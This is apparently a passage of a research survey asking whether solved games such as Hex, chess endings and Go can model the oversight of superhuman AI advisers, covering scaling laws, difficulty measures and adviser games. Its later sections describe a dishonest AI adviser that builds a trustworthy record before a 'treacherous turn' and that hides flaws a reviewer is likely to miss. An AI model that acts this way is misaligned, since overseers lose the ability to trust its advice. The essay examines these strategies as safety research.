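The rating cannot rise above 0, and the fit has a floor of 570 − 270n, roughly the level of random play. Between these limits, ten times as much computation adds 510 points, and widening the board by one subtracts 430. An agent therefore needs about seven times as much computation (10^(430/510)) to play perfectly on the next size of board. The formula gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for the 7×7 board, 2.4 × 10¹⁵ for 8×8 and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for 9×9.

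The number of positions grows far faster than this. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 130 million. (Some of these arrangements can't occur in a real game.) A table of positions would have to grow almost as fast, but a learning program can apply what it learns in one position to many others.

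Jones tested the prediction by fitting the relation to the smaller boards only and comparing it with the results on the larger ones. Jones plots the error as residual variance, which measures how far the actual ratings lie from the predicted curve, but doesn't give a single number for it. The error starts small and falls exponentially as the fit includes more of the small boards.

The test stops at 9×9 boards because that is the largest size on which MoHex plays perfectly. On a larger board, an agent that stopped improving might have reached perfect play or might be stuck, and matches between agents wouldn't show which. Jones also warns that such smooth behaviour could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

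Some knowledge of play also carries over between board sizes. In *AlphaViT* (2024), networks trained on small boards generalised to larger boards after further training on those larger boards.

None of this measures oversight. An overseer's chance of catching a mistake might fall smoothly as the board grows or drop sharply at some size. A researcher could find out by measuring how often a weak judge notices blunders on boards up to 6×6, predicting the rate for 9×9, and using a perfect player to check the prediction.

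### Different games, different curves

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, asked whether other games follow similar relations. They trained agents on Connect Four, on Pentago, in which players try to get five marbles in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement, and on Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. They measured playing strength on a scale where ten times the strength equals 400 rating points, and found that strength grows as a power of the computation used in training:

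strength ∝ C^α

A larger exponent α means that extra computation helps more. They calculated an exponent for Hex from Jones's results.

| Game | Legal moves per turn | Average length in moves | α | Computation needed to gain 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | up to 81 | – | 1.3 | 6 times as much |
| Connect Four | up to 7 | 25 | 0.55 | 66 times as much |
| Pentago | up to 288 | 17 | 0.55 | 66 times as much |
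| Oware | up to 6 | 100 | 0.37 | 500 times as much |

Oware has the fewest legal moves per turn and the lowest exponent, but Pentago and Connect Four have the same exponent even though Pentago has about 40 times as many legal moves. The number of legal moves therefore doesn't predict how quickly a program improves. Applying the Hex exponent to Connect Four would underestimate the computation needed by a factor of 11.

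Training and network design may also contribute to these differences, along with the games themselves. The Oware agents had not finished training, so their exponents might have risen with more time. Neumann and Gros cannot explain the gap between Hex and the other games, but they point out that they varied only the width of their networks, while Jones varied both depth and width.

"Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model" used AlphaZero agents trained on Connect Four and Pentago to estimate the best network size for a given amount of training compute. If the same relation holds for Go, chess and shogi, the networks DeepMind trained for those games were up to 100 times smaller than they should have been. DeepMind may have used networks that were too small, or the relation may not hold for such large games. Results from Connect Four and Pentago can't settle which is true.

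Whether a pattern holds also depends on what is measured. In Connect Four, larger networks won more games, but their estimates of who was winning in randomly generated positions barely improved, and the largest networks' estimates got worse. An overseer who has to judge whatever position an adviser presents needs accurate estimates in unusual positions too.

In a follow-up paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each position occurred while the agents trained. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common position occurred about a hundredth as often as the most common. Word frequencies follow the same pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law. Agents of every size judged common positions more accurately than rare ones. This was surprising because the common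 positions come early in the game, where an exact solver needs far more time.

In Oware and checkers, networks beyond a certain size played worse as they grew. Neumann and Gros attribute this to the way the games end. Players remove pieces as they go, and there are few ways to arrange the last two or three, so the same endings occur often. Ranked by frequency, the top Oware positions are all openings, but from about the 164th onwards more than 80 per cent are endings. The largest Oware networks judged endings better than smaller networks did, but openings worse. Their accuracy on openings improved early in training and later declined. A simple search can handle a nearly empty board anyway, so their better judgement of endings didn't make up for their worse judgement of openings.

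In 2022, Neumann and Gros blamed the Oware results on the format in which the program received the board. They later hypothesized that large networks forget the openings while learning the endings. The evidence is clearer for Oware than for checkers, and leaving late positions out of training doesn't solve the problem. But tests on only Connect Four and Pentago, where the board fills up, would not have shown that larger networks could do worse.

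Performance can also change abruptly between board sizes of the same game. The Chomp agents found every winning move on a 10×10 board but fewer than half on a 10×11 board. A larger game can also be easier to summarise. Garrido Merchán's hand-written network had to store about 18 in every thousand positions as special cases in noughts and crosses, but only seven in every thousand in the much larger game of Connect Four on a reduced board.

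### Errors as pieces are added

Chess tablebases allow a direct test of what happens as a problem grows. Haque (2021) compared the engine Leela with the tables for three-, four- and five-piece endings, and counted every move that worsened the result. Haque tested the network's immediate choice and searches of 400, 800 or 1,600 positions per move.

| Positions evaluated per move | Errors with three pieces | Errors with four pieces | Errors with five pieces |
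|---|---|---|---|
| none (immediate choice) | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The error rate rose with each added piece, but not by a fixed multiple that could predict the rate for six pieces. Without search, the rate rose 25-fold from three pieces to four and eightfold from four to five. With a search that evaluated 1,600 positions, it rose about 65-fold from four to five. Part of the increase may reflect the choice of endings. The five-piece figures come from a 1 per cent sample of a single ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). Haque chose this ending partly because it contains difficult positions.

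Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, also tested an early version of Leela's network on the same three- and four-piece endings. Their combined counts for four pieces give the early network an error rate of 10 per cent without search and 0.8 per cent with a search of 400 positions. The fully trained network without search did better than the early network with or without it, so an extrapolation from one stage of training would not have held for another.

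More search usually helped, but not always. In one five-piece position, Leela chose a winning move immediately and still chose one after evaluating up to 36 positions. From 37 to 80,187 evaluated positions, it chose moves that only drew, and then it found a winning move again. An experimenter who stopped at 1,600 positions would have seen more search turn a right answer into a wrong one, with no sign that this would reverse.

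Sadmine and colleagues' comparison of Leela and Stockfish gives these error rates without search for each number of pieces.

| Engine | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.01% | 1.48% | 1.63% |
| Leela | 0.13% | 0.88% | 1.69% |

Stockfish is better than Leela with three pieces on the board, Leela is better with four, and Stockfish is narrowly better with five. Which pieces are on the board matters at least as much as how many. In drawn five-piece positions, Stockfish erred 0.08 per cent of the time with king, queen and bishop against king and pawn, but 7.5 per cent of the time when a knight replaced the queen.

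A test on Go shows that a remedy that works in small chess endings may not work elsewhere. Haque, Husna and colleagues used Go endings in which the board splits into regions that don't affect one another, so an exact solver can analyse each region and combine the results. The solver played White in 120 positions that White should win by half a point, and won them all. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, lost 11 when it evaluated 100 positions per move.

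In chess, evaluating 1,600 positions removed almost all of Leela's errors. In Go, increasing KataGo's search from 100 positions to more than 100,000 brought only small and inconsistent improvements. In one puzzle, KataGo still hadn't found the only winning move after searching 200,000 positions, and it put White's chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent when White could force a win. The Go puzzles are difficult and decided by the smallest possible margin, so KataGo's error rate in ordinary games may be quite different.

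### A large space and an unlisted one

A problem can be larger than a solved game because it has more positions under the same rules, or because nobody has a complete list of the possible actions. Go is large only in the first sense, since a program can list every legal move in any position and determine exactly which position results from each.

Programs that learn games depend on a list of possible moves. The method Boige and colleagues tested replaces a table of positions with a neural network, so it can handle a game too large to tabulate, but it still tries every legal move at each step of training. According to *Learning to Play*, DeepMind needed to change only the input and output layers of AlphaZero's network to move between Go, chess and shogi. The output layer gives a probability to each possible move, so the designers must know the possible moves before training starts.

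The officials deciding how much outside testing to require for a new AI model have no such list. Suppose they compare no testing, one month and three months, and correctly conclude that one month is best. Then somebody proposes that companies should instead buy insurance against accidents, and this turns out to be safer and cheaper. The original comparison was correct, but its winner is no longer the best policy available. If L is the set of options the officials have listed, A is the set of all real options and u(a) is how good option a is, then

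max over L of u(a) ≤ max over A of u(a)

Even if the officials calculate the left side perfectly, they don't know how far it falls below the right side. They could list more options, but they wouldn't know when to stop. A Hex player never has this problem, because every stone must go on the board.

One objection is that written work does have a complete list of possible actions, because every program or policy document is a finite string of characters. A 100-character line using the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard has about 10¹⁹⁸ possible forms, more than the number of positions in Go, but a computer could list them in principle. The objection is right for some tasks, such as writing a program to an exact specification or finding a proof that Lean will accept, which are searches through a very large but listable space. The Hex result is encouraging for these tasks, though their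 curves could still differ from Hex's as much as Oware's does.

In policy, we could list possible wordings of a law without knowing what each would do, because its effects depend on how companies and courts respond. Many coding tasks have a milder version of this problem. A reviewer can check whether a change works, but a different feature that nobody proposed might have served users better.

Jones could predict results on larger boards because one number, the width of the board, describes how the problem grows. The legal moves are always the empty cells, the winning condition stays the same, and a rating of 0 always means perfect play. A research proposal has no such number. Two proposals with the same page count or reading time may differ greatly in how many alternative explanations a reviewer has to think of. Moving from Hex to research also changes the goal, the possible actions and the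 meaning of a correct answer. Jones's experiment kept all of these fixed, so even a perfect fit across the seven board sizes would be no evidence about what happens when they change.

To study one part of this difference in a solved game, researchers could show the overseer only a third of the legal moves while letting the adviser recommend any legal move. They could then use the full table to count how often the overseer accepted a bad recommendation or rejected a good one that wasn't on its list. Repeating this on several board sizes would show whether an incomplete list causes more errors on larger boards. But the researchers would be hiding moves they already knew about, whereas the best option in a policy debate may be missing because nobody has thought of it.

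## Does difficulty measured in games predict difficulty elsewhere?

Widening a board makes a whole game harder, but an overseer judges one decision at a time, and decisions within a game vary greatly in difficulty. Anderson and colleagues wanted to predict which chess decisions people get wrong, using features that other kinds of decision might share. They chose the number of options and the number of those that are mistakes. Both numbers exist wherever someone picks from a list and can pick badly. Blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders, combines the two. If it predicted errors equally well outside chess, a researcher could find a chess ending as difficult as a given code review and use it to predict how often the reviewer would make mistakes.

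### What predicts mistakes in chess endings

Anderson and colleagues started with about 200 million games from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play online, and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They extracted every position with at most six pieces, left out those already lost for the player to move, and used a tablebase to label every legal move. That gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by experts.

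Real players blunder less often than they would by moving at random, and a single extra number describes how much less. If β is the blunder potential and a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the expected error rate is

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The formula fit best with c at about 15 for amateurs and about 100 for experts. With those values, it gives amateurs an error rate of 6 per cent when half the legal moves are blunders and 38 per cent when nine in ten are. For experts, the rates are 1 and 8 per cent.

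The position mattered more than the player's rating or the time left. A player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97 per cent of the points. Yet among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, the strongest blundered more often than the weakest did in positions where blunder potential was 0.2 lower. Similarly, players with over a minute left for the rest of the game blundered more often than players with about ten seconds left did in positions where blunder potential was 0.2 lower.

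Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict blunders, using 600,000 amateur decisions, half of which were blunders. Using blunder potential alone, it was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent using only the players' ratings and 53 per cent using only the time remaining. Adding other measures of the position raised accuracy to 75 per cent, and adding ratings and time as well did not improve it. In an online quiz, 720 people looked at pairs of positions and said in which one White had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, and the program was right 79 per cent of the time. But most of the program's accuracy came from blunder potential, which can only be calculated with a tablebase.

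Skill still matters, but differences between positions dominate any mixed sample, because some endings offer almost no way to go wrong and others have a single saving move. When Anderson and colleagues examined 25 positions separately, each with more than 500 recorded blunders, ratings alone predicted errors 62 per cent of the time.

In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues show, the player could force a win and could do no worse than draw, so the blunders weren't calculated risks. An overseer who always sided with the higher-rated of two amateur advisers would make more mistakes in those positions than one who sided with the lower-rated.

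### Counting the wrong options in code and research

Anderson and colleagues hoped that others would ask the same questions about medicine and driving, such as whether a doctor's experience or the difficulty of the case better predicts a wrong diagnosis. To measure a case's blunder potential, someone would have to list the doctor's options and mark the wrong ones.

If a bug makes an online shop charge some customers twice, a programmer could make an astronomical number of edits to the shop's program, and almost all of them would break it or do nothing useful. Counting them all would give every bug, however easy, a blunder potential of almost exactly 1. A researcher would therefore have to count only plausible edits, perhaps by asking 20 programmers for a fix. If 12 of the fixes were wrong, the blunder potential would be 0.6. But 20 better programmers might produce only four wrong fixes, which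 would lower it to 0.2 for the same bug, whereas blunder potential in chess doesn't depend on who is playing.

Someone also has to decide which 12 fixes are wrong. For the double charge, tests would catch many of them, and an experienced engineer could look for others. Research plans are much harder to label. The plans might differ in their comparison groups, their sample sizes and the rival explanations they try to rule out, and the researcher would need to know which ones would have led to the right answer. Experts could vote, but above the human ceiling their votes would be weak evidence of which plans were wrong.

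Many of these options are also better or worse by degrees. Even in chess, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for mistakes in positions outside the solved endings. A cut-off of 5 percentage points instead of 10 would have counted more moves as mistakes and raised the blunder potential of many positions.

Blunder potential also treats all wrong options as equally tempting. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) contains 3,500 chess questions for language models. Some ask for Stockfish's evaluation of a position and offer five answers, spaced two pawns apart. To make these questions harder, the researchers can space the answers one pawn apart, so that the wrong ones are easier to mistake for the right one. Blunder potential stays at 0.8, because four of the five answers are still wrong.

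Outside chess, *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) tries to measure this temptation by having a language model judge how plausible possible answers to a question are. One version has the model compare answers two at a time, but on a trivia question about which snooker player was nicknamed "The Grinder", many of its preferences contradicted one another. Better models may be more consistent, but the scores would still reflect a particular model's plausibility judgments, and someone would still have to know the right answer.

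A researcher can use a tablebase to count exactly how many of the opponent's replies would punish a blunder. If few would, the player may be tempted by the move because it is hard to see that it is a blunder. Anderson and colleagues found that players blundered more often when mistakes were hard to punish in positions with only one sound move, but less often in positions with only one possible blunder. They couldn't explain the second result. An overseer has to see what is wrong with a move somebody else has recommended, and this measure is closer to that problem than blunder potential is.

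### Ranking problems by who solves them

Researchers who study language models usually measure a question's difficulty by giving it to many models and seeing how many fail, rather than by listing wrong options. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty as the share of a chosen set of models that answer incorrectly, and notes that the result depends on which models are in the set.

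Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and university examinations, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a solver with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d − θ))

When ability (θ) equals difficulty (d), the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. One unit of extra ability raises it to 73 per cent, and two units raise it to 88 per cent. This is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent, and one unit is worth about 174 rating points. Neither θ nor d is known in advance, so a program searches for the values that best fit a table of which solver got which question right.

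If every solver has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a count of failures. Unlike a count, it places questions and solvers on one scale and can allow for missing answers. But it assumes that a more able solver is more likely to answer any given question correctly, which is false for the chess positions where stronger amateurs blundered more.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used this method to test whether training on problems of one difficulty helps with problems of another. They took six sets of questions in English, covering school science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each set, they estimated every question's difficulty from the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on a public leaderboard, then sorted the questions into ten groups of equal size,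 from easiest to hardest. As a check, they tested newer models that hadn't contributed to the estimates, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest.

They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the correct answers from one group at a time. They tested each trained model on the other nine groups and compared it with the same model before training. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and at large gaps some models did worse than before training. On one set of reasoning problems, training on the hardest questions made a model worse at easy ones. On the school science questions, training at any level of difficulty made almost no difference at the other levels. Grade-school mathematics was a partial exception, because the Qwen models made moderate gains across levels, though the Llama models did not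 at most levels.

The difficulty estimates also had little to do with what people consider difficult. Kordi and colleagues compared them with school grades, experts' ratings, the length of questions and answers, and the number of reasoning steps. The closest match was with answer length in competition mathematics, with a correlation of 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1. The number of reasoning steps correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 in grade-school mathematics but −0.08 in competition mathematics. So even within mathematics, a measure that works on one set of problems can fail on another, and applying a chess scale to research would be a much larger jump.

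Earlier studies reported more transfer between difficulty levels. Kordi and colleagues think those studies overestimated it, partly because they relied on human ratings and compared only two or three broad levels. The training method may also matter. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train each model on one of five difficulty levels of mathematics problems. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. Their average scores across all five levels were nearly the same, so the averages hid this difference.

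Oversight requires transfer from easy problems to hard ones, because people can train an overseer only on problems whose answers they can check and will then use it on problems they can't. The results of both studies are discouraging, but they used small models and tested whether the models could answer questions, not whether they could judge someone else's answers. Kordi and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which models trained to grade answers could improve on harder problems, while models trained to produce answers did not necessarily improve.

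A solved game would allow a cleaner version of this experiment. Researchers could train an overseer on chess endings within ten moves of mate, then measure how many blunders it catches in endings 20, 40 and 70 moves from mate. They would have both the difficulty scale and the correct answers, even for endings too hard for humans.

### Measuring beyond the best solver

A difficulty scale for superhuman work has to tell hard problems apart even when nobody can solve them. Scales based on solvers' results can't do this. If every AI model fails a question, the Rasch model fits the results better the higher the question's difficulty is set, so the results put no upper limit on that difficulty. Statistical software can produce a finite number by assuming that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but it will give the same number to every question that all the models failed, even if next year's models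 will solve one and no model will solve another for a century.

Scales computed from the problem itself don't have this limit. One chess ending may be 20 moves from mate and another 78, even if no available player wins either. The same approach works for some problems outside games. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) states planning problems in a formal language and measures their difficulty by the number of steps in the shortest plan that reaches the goal. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes another scale, based on the smallest number of computational steps needed to solve a problem. But finding either minimum requires an exact solution and a proof that nothing shorter works.

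A position that measures as more difficult isn't always harder for the player. In the race to 15, distance to win predicted beginners' errors well, but it stopped predicting errors once players had discovered the rule. Anderson and colleagues tested their formula only on humans, and its parameter c might not stay constant for a superhuman engine as blunder potential rises. Researchers could check this by fitting the formula to engines' errors in tablebase positions.

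Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to score problems by the demands they make, without solving them or counting who fails. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding what other people believe. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A language model applied them to 16,108 questions, and people checked a sample of its scores. A question with ten simple additions scores higher on "volume" than a question with one, but no higher on quantitative reasoning. The rubrics therefore distinguish between problems that give more chances to make a mistake and problems that need more ability, which distance to win does not do.

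Zhou and colleagues used the scores to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly. These predictions were more accurate than those of two methods that worked directly from the question's text, especially on kinds of task the predictor had not seen. The rubrics could in principle apply to a research plan. But the researchers' test contained very few good questions at level 5 or above, and they expect that a single rubric running from 0 to 10 would challenge the best human and machine annotators. A rubric can therefore rate problems that the best solver cannot solve only as long as someone can still recognise what those problems demand.

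| Scale | What a researcher needs | Can it rank problems that every solver fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Blunder potential | Every option and its exact value | Yes |
| Distance to win, or length of the shortest plan | An exact solution | Yes |
| Share of solvers who fail, or Rasch difficulty | Graded answers from many solvers | No |
| Zhou and colleagues' rubrics | Someone who can recognise what the problem demands | Up to that person's or model's limit |

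Difficulty scales based on solvers' results already cover both games and other work. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) uses Easy2Hard-Bench, which includes chess puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems and rates their difficulty from human results. But online chess puzzles and programming contests attract different people, so the same rating needn't mean the same difficulty in both.

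Researchers could give chess puzzles and programming problems to one group of language models and fit a single Rasch scale. A typical model in that group would then be about equally likely to fail a puzzle and a programming problem with the same score. This would not hold for other solvers, such as a chess engine, which would find nearly every puzzle easy and couldn't attempt the programming problem. The scale would also give no information about problems that no model in the group could solve, which are the ones that matter most in overseeing superhuman AI.

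### Many small choices or a few critical ones

Two equally hard tasks can differ in where the difficulty lies. Quality may be the sum of many small choices, or it may depend on avoiding a few serious mistakes while most choices hardly matter. A writer on an AI safety forum used chess to work out what this difference means for someone comparing two advisers, but did not expect the answer to settle any larger argument about AI.

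Chess ratings run from about 800 to 3500. A player with an advantage of 300 points should score about 85 per cent, which is enough to tell the two players apart fairly reliably. Steps of 300 points therefore divide chess into about ten levels. Now treat a game as 30 choices that all matter equally. The better player's advantage grows in proportion to the number of choices, while luck partly cancels out and grows only with its square root. A whole game therefore separates players √30 times as clearly as one choice does, and the number of levels that a single choice can reveal is

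10 / √30 ≈ 1.8

When two advisers are one level apart, the stronger has a 300-point advantage over a whole game but only about a 55-point advantage on a single choice, so it would give the better recommendation only about 58 per cent of the time. Even an overseer who could always tell which of two moves was better would learn very little about which adviser was stronger from one pair of recommendations. The overseer would need about 30 pairs to be as sure as after a complete game.

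These figures are rough. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* objects to counting levels this way because a match of ten chess games separates players more clearly than one game, and so seems to have more levels, but takes no more knowledge to play. Dividing by the square root of the number of equal choices corrects for this repetition, but that number is itself a guess. With 60 choices instead of 30, each choice would reveal 1.3 levels.

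The top of the scale is also uncertain. In 2015, when the best engines were rated above 3200, *depth of satisficing* estimated that perfect play would be rated below 3500. If perfect play were instead rated 5000, chess would have about 15 levels and each of 30 choices would reveal 2.7. A single recommendation would still be weak evidence about which of two advisers was one level stronger.

In the other kind of task, a player's strength depends on rarely making a serious mistake. Suppose one adviser blunders once in 30 moves and another once in 300, and their other moves are equally good. Over a game of 30 moves, the first avoids every blunder 36 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. Yet on any single move, the chance that neither blunders is 96 per cent, and their advice is then equally good. An overseer who picked between them at random would blunder about once in 55 moves, which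 is much closer to the worse adviser's record than to the better one's.

Chess seems to have much of this second character. *Playing Strength* cites the chess programmer Tord Romstad's observation that a player's results depend mainly on the quality of their worst moves, not their best or average ones. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) measures the gap between the best move and the second best. The gap stays small in some phases of a game and is often large in others, so that finding one particular move becomes critical. In one of Ding Liren's games, Stockfish rated the best move at +0.19 pawns and the second best at −0.58, and Ding played a move rated −0.65.

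However, players often recognise critical moments. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) finds that players at every level chose the best move more often when its lead over the second best was larger than average. Some of these moves are obvious, such as recapturing a piece. When the lead is small, players also have less reason to look for the very best move. The dangerous positions for an overseer are those where one move is much better than the rest but doesn't look it, so an experimenter can't identify them from the size of the lead alone.

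When quality is spread over many small choices, an organisation can judge an adviser by sampling its recommendations and averaging the overseer's verdicts, since missing a few bad ones does little harm. That average can be badly misleading if the result depends on a few critical choices. An overseer might judge 97 per cent of an adviser's moves correctly and still lose most games, because the other 3 per cent decided them. With a tablebase, an experimenter can score the overseer separately on positions where a blunder was possible and positions where it wasn't.

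In research and programming, some outcomes depend on many small decisions and others on a single one. A paper's clarity depends on hundreds of small decisions, but its main result may depend on one step, as with the sign error that invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts. Code becomes readable gradually, while a single unchecked input can let an attacker in. An organisation can learn something about its own work by reviewing past failures and counting how many came from one bad decision. This doesn't require exact values, but it leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. If single decisions caused most of the failures, an overseer's average accuracy on chess moves would be a poor guide, and its accuracy on the critical moves would be more relevant.

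## Does it matter that games have an opponent?

A single bad move can lose a game of chess because the opponent can exploit it. A physicist who misreads an instrument has no opponent and can usually measure again. A minimax value is the best result a player can guarantee against the strongest possible opponent, so a difficulty scale built on minimax values may exaggerate how hard work is when nobody is trying to obstruct it. But if people rely on an AI system's advice for that work, a dishonest system may act as their adversary.

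A chess player faces an opponent who gains whatever the player loses. An engineer designing a battery faces chemistry that may be very hard to understand but doesn't change in response to the engineer's attempts. A manager who asks an AI system which battery design to fund faces the same chemistry, but the AI may have the goal of making the project fail.

### Who chooses the next step

Suppose the manager can fund a safe plan worth 4 points or a bold plan that leads to one of three further steps, worth 9, 6 and 0.

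```
             ┌── safe plan ── 4
choose now ──┤
             │                            ┌── 9
             └── bold plan ── next step ──┼── 6

└── 0
```

The value of the bold plan depends on who chooses the next step.

| Who chooses the next step | Value of the bold plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, who can tell the steps apart | 9 | bold |
| Chance, with equal odds | (9 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 5 | bold |
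| An opponent | 0 | safe |
| An adviser, honest with probability p, whom the manager always obeys | 9p | bold if p is above 44% |

A minimax calculation always uses the opponent's row. Applied to the battery, it would reject a plan that is better on average just because the plan could have a bad result, even though nobody is trying to bring that result about.

If the steps are too technical for the manager to tell apart, the manager's own choice is worth 5 points, the same as a random one. Always obeying the adviser is better only if the adviser is honest more than 56 per cent of the time. Below 56 per cent, the manager is in the same position as the chess players in Miller and colleagues' proposed experiment.

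### Nature doesn't change its strategy

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book from the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argues that scientists and chess players need different habits of mind. In the chapter *Progress and Entropy*, he imagines the scientist's enemy, disorder, as one of two devils. The "Manichaean" devil is determined to win, bluffs, and changes its policy when anyone begins to understand it. The "Augustinian" devil is only a measure of our ignorance. It may take all our skill to understand, but once we do, it doesn't change its policy to confuse us again.

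Wiener concludes that a scientist's best moments matter most because there is time to recover from mistakes, while a chess player's worst moments matter most because an alert opponent needs only one mistake to win. Suppose a task has ten steps and a worker gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. If an opponent punishes every mistake, the worker has to get all ten right the first time, which happens in 11 per cent of attempts (0.8¹⁰). If the worker can recognise a failed step and try it up to three times, each step succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time and the whole task 92 per cent.

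A chess scale could therefore make a research problem look much harder than it is. But the 92 per cent chance of getting everything right depends on recognising failed steps. A researcher who doesn't know that a step has failed won't repeat it, so the chance drops back to 11 per cent. Undetected failures can make research beyond human ability this difficult even without an opponent.

Wiener thought it a mistake for scientists to plan for the worst, because a physicist who guards against tricks that nature never plays has less time for experiments. He wrote that "Nature plays fair", but made an exception for some living things, since a germ can mutate just when doctors seem to have beaten it. He also warned that scientists' trust, though useful in the laboratory, makes them easy to fool in war and politics.

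Code and policy involve an opponent in some cases but not others. An ordinary bug doesn't change while a programmer looks for it, but an attacker searches for bugs the programmer missed. Companies subject to a new testing rule may not want it to fail, but some will look for ways around it.

Even in games, minimax reasoning can be a poor guide to beating a real opponent. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a later article by Wiener, points out that nobody can trace every chain of best replies in a game as complicated as checkers. There is also no reason to think that doing so would be the best policy against an opponent with the same limits as the player. A chess program that starts without its queen is losing by any minimax standard, yet LeelaQueenOdds, a program built for that handicap, does far better with it than Stockfish. When every move loses against perfect play,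 the program has to choose the moves that people find hardest to answer, and a table of wins, draws and losses doesn't identify them.

A dishonest adviser makes it necessary to plan for the worst case, even when the problem itself has no opponent. Suppose a reviewer would overlook 50 of the 1,000 flaws that a research plan might contain. If flaws arise by accident and all are equally likely, the reviewer misses 5 per cent of them on average. An adviser who can predict the reviewer's mistakes can pick every flaw from those 50, and the reviewer then misses all of them.

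The same effect appears in Miller and colleagues' task without an opponent, where the player chooses inputs to a mathematical function and can judge the output only roughly. They expect an adviser to recommend inputs that the player would accept from a random source. The true payoff would then be much better or much worse than it looked, depending on whether the adviser is loyal. So the player must consider why the adviser recommended those inputs as well as how good they look.

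Worst-case thinking suits this situation, but minimax values measure how much damage a bad recommendation would do, not how likely the player is to accept it.

### Two games with doors

A dishonest adviser would like to fake whatever an honest one does to prove its honesty. Game theorists call the result a separating equilibrium if the two types behave differently enough for the person being advised to tell them apart, and a pooling equilibrium if they don't. Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with two games.

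In both, a player must open two of many doors, one at a time, and keeps whatever is behind them. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The adviser knows what is behind every door and suggests a door before each choice. The adviser wants the player to do well if it is honest and badly if it is dishonest.

Miller and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose there are ten doors, the great prize is worth 10 points and the small one 2. An honest adviser points to the great prize first. If the player finds it, the player trusts the next suggestion too and collects 12 points. A dishonest adviser could earn the same trust by pointing to the great prize first, and then point to an empty door, but the player would still leave with 10 points. It does better by pointing to an empty door at once, because the player then ignores the adviser and opens one of the other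 nine at random, for an average of 1.3 points.

Receiving the great prize is therefore convincing proof that the adviser is honest, because a dishonest adviser would never give it away. Following the first suggestion is better than opening two doors at random if the chance that the adviser is honest is above 10 per cent.

The other game adds a trap behind one of the empty doors. The trap does nothing if the player opens that door first, but takes away a lot of points, say 100, if the player opens it second.

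| What the adviser does | Player's average total, no trap | Player's average total, with trap |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: great prize, then small prize | 12 | 12 |
| Dishonest: empty door, after which the player ignores it | 1.3 | −9.8 |
| Dishonest: great prize, then the worst remaining door | 10 | −90 |

Now the dishonest adviser gives away the great prize, since it can more than recover the loss on the next turn. A dishonest adviser would copy anything an honest one could do to win trust. If it always does, the player learns nothing about the adviser's honesty from finding the great prize. With these numbers, the player should follow the second suggestion only if the chance that the adviser was honest was already above 87 per cent.

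A good record is therefore evidence of honesty only if a dishonest adviser would have lost more by building the record than it could later gain by exploiting it. An AI system that has written a thousand sound changes to a program may be waiting to exploit that record on a change that matters more. Miller and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to stop.

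The dishonest adviser gains from copying only when the trap does more than 9.75 points of damage. An organisation that can limit the damage from any single decision could therefore make good behaviour on valuable tasks informative again. Limiting the damage is easier for a change that programmers can reverse than for a national policy or the release of a powerful AI model.

Real advice is harder to evaluate than advice in the games. The player recognises the great prize on opening the door, but a reviewer may not know whether a research proposal was valuable even after paying for the work.

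### Deception Chess

In October 2023, a forum user called Zane proposed testing dishonest advice on human chess players. A weak player would face a stronger opponent while getting help from three advisers, all stronger than the opponent. One adviser would be honest and two would try to make the player lose, and the player would not know which was which. The advisers could explain their recommendations but not use chess engines, because the test was whether the player could follow an expert's own reasoning. Zane was the honest adviser in the first game and reported on it in *Deception Chess* (2023).

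| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale | new to chess |
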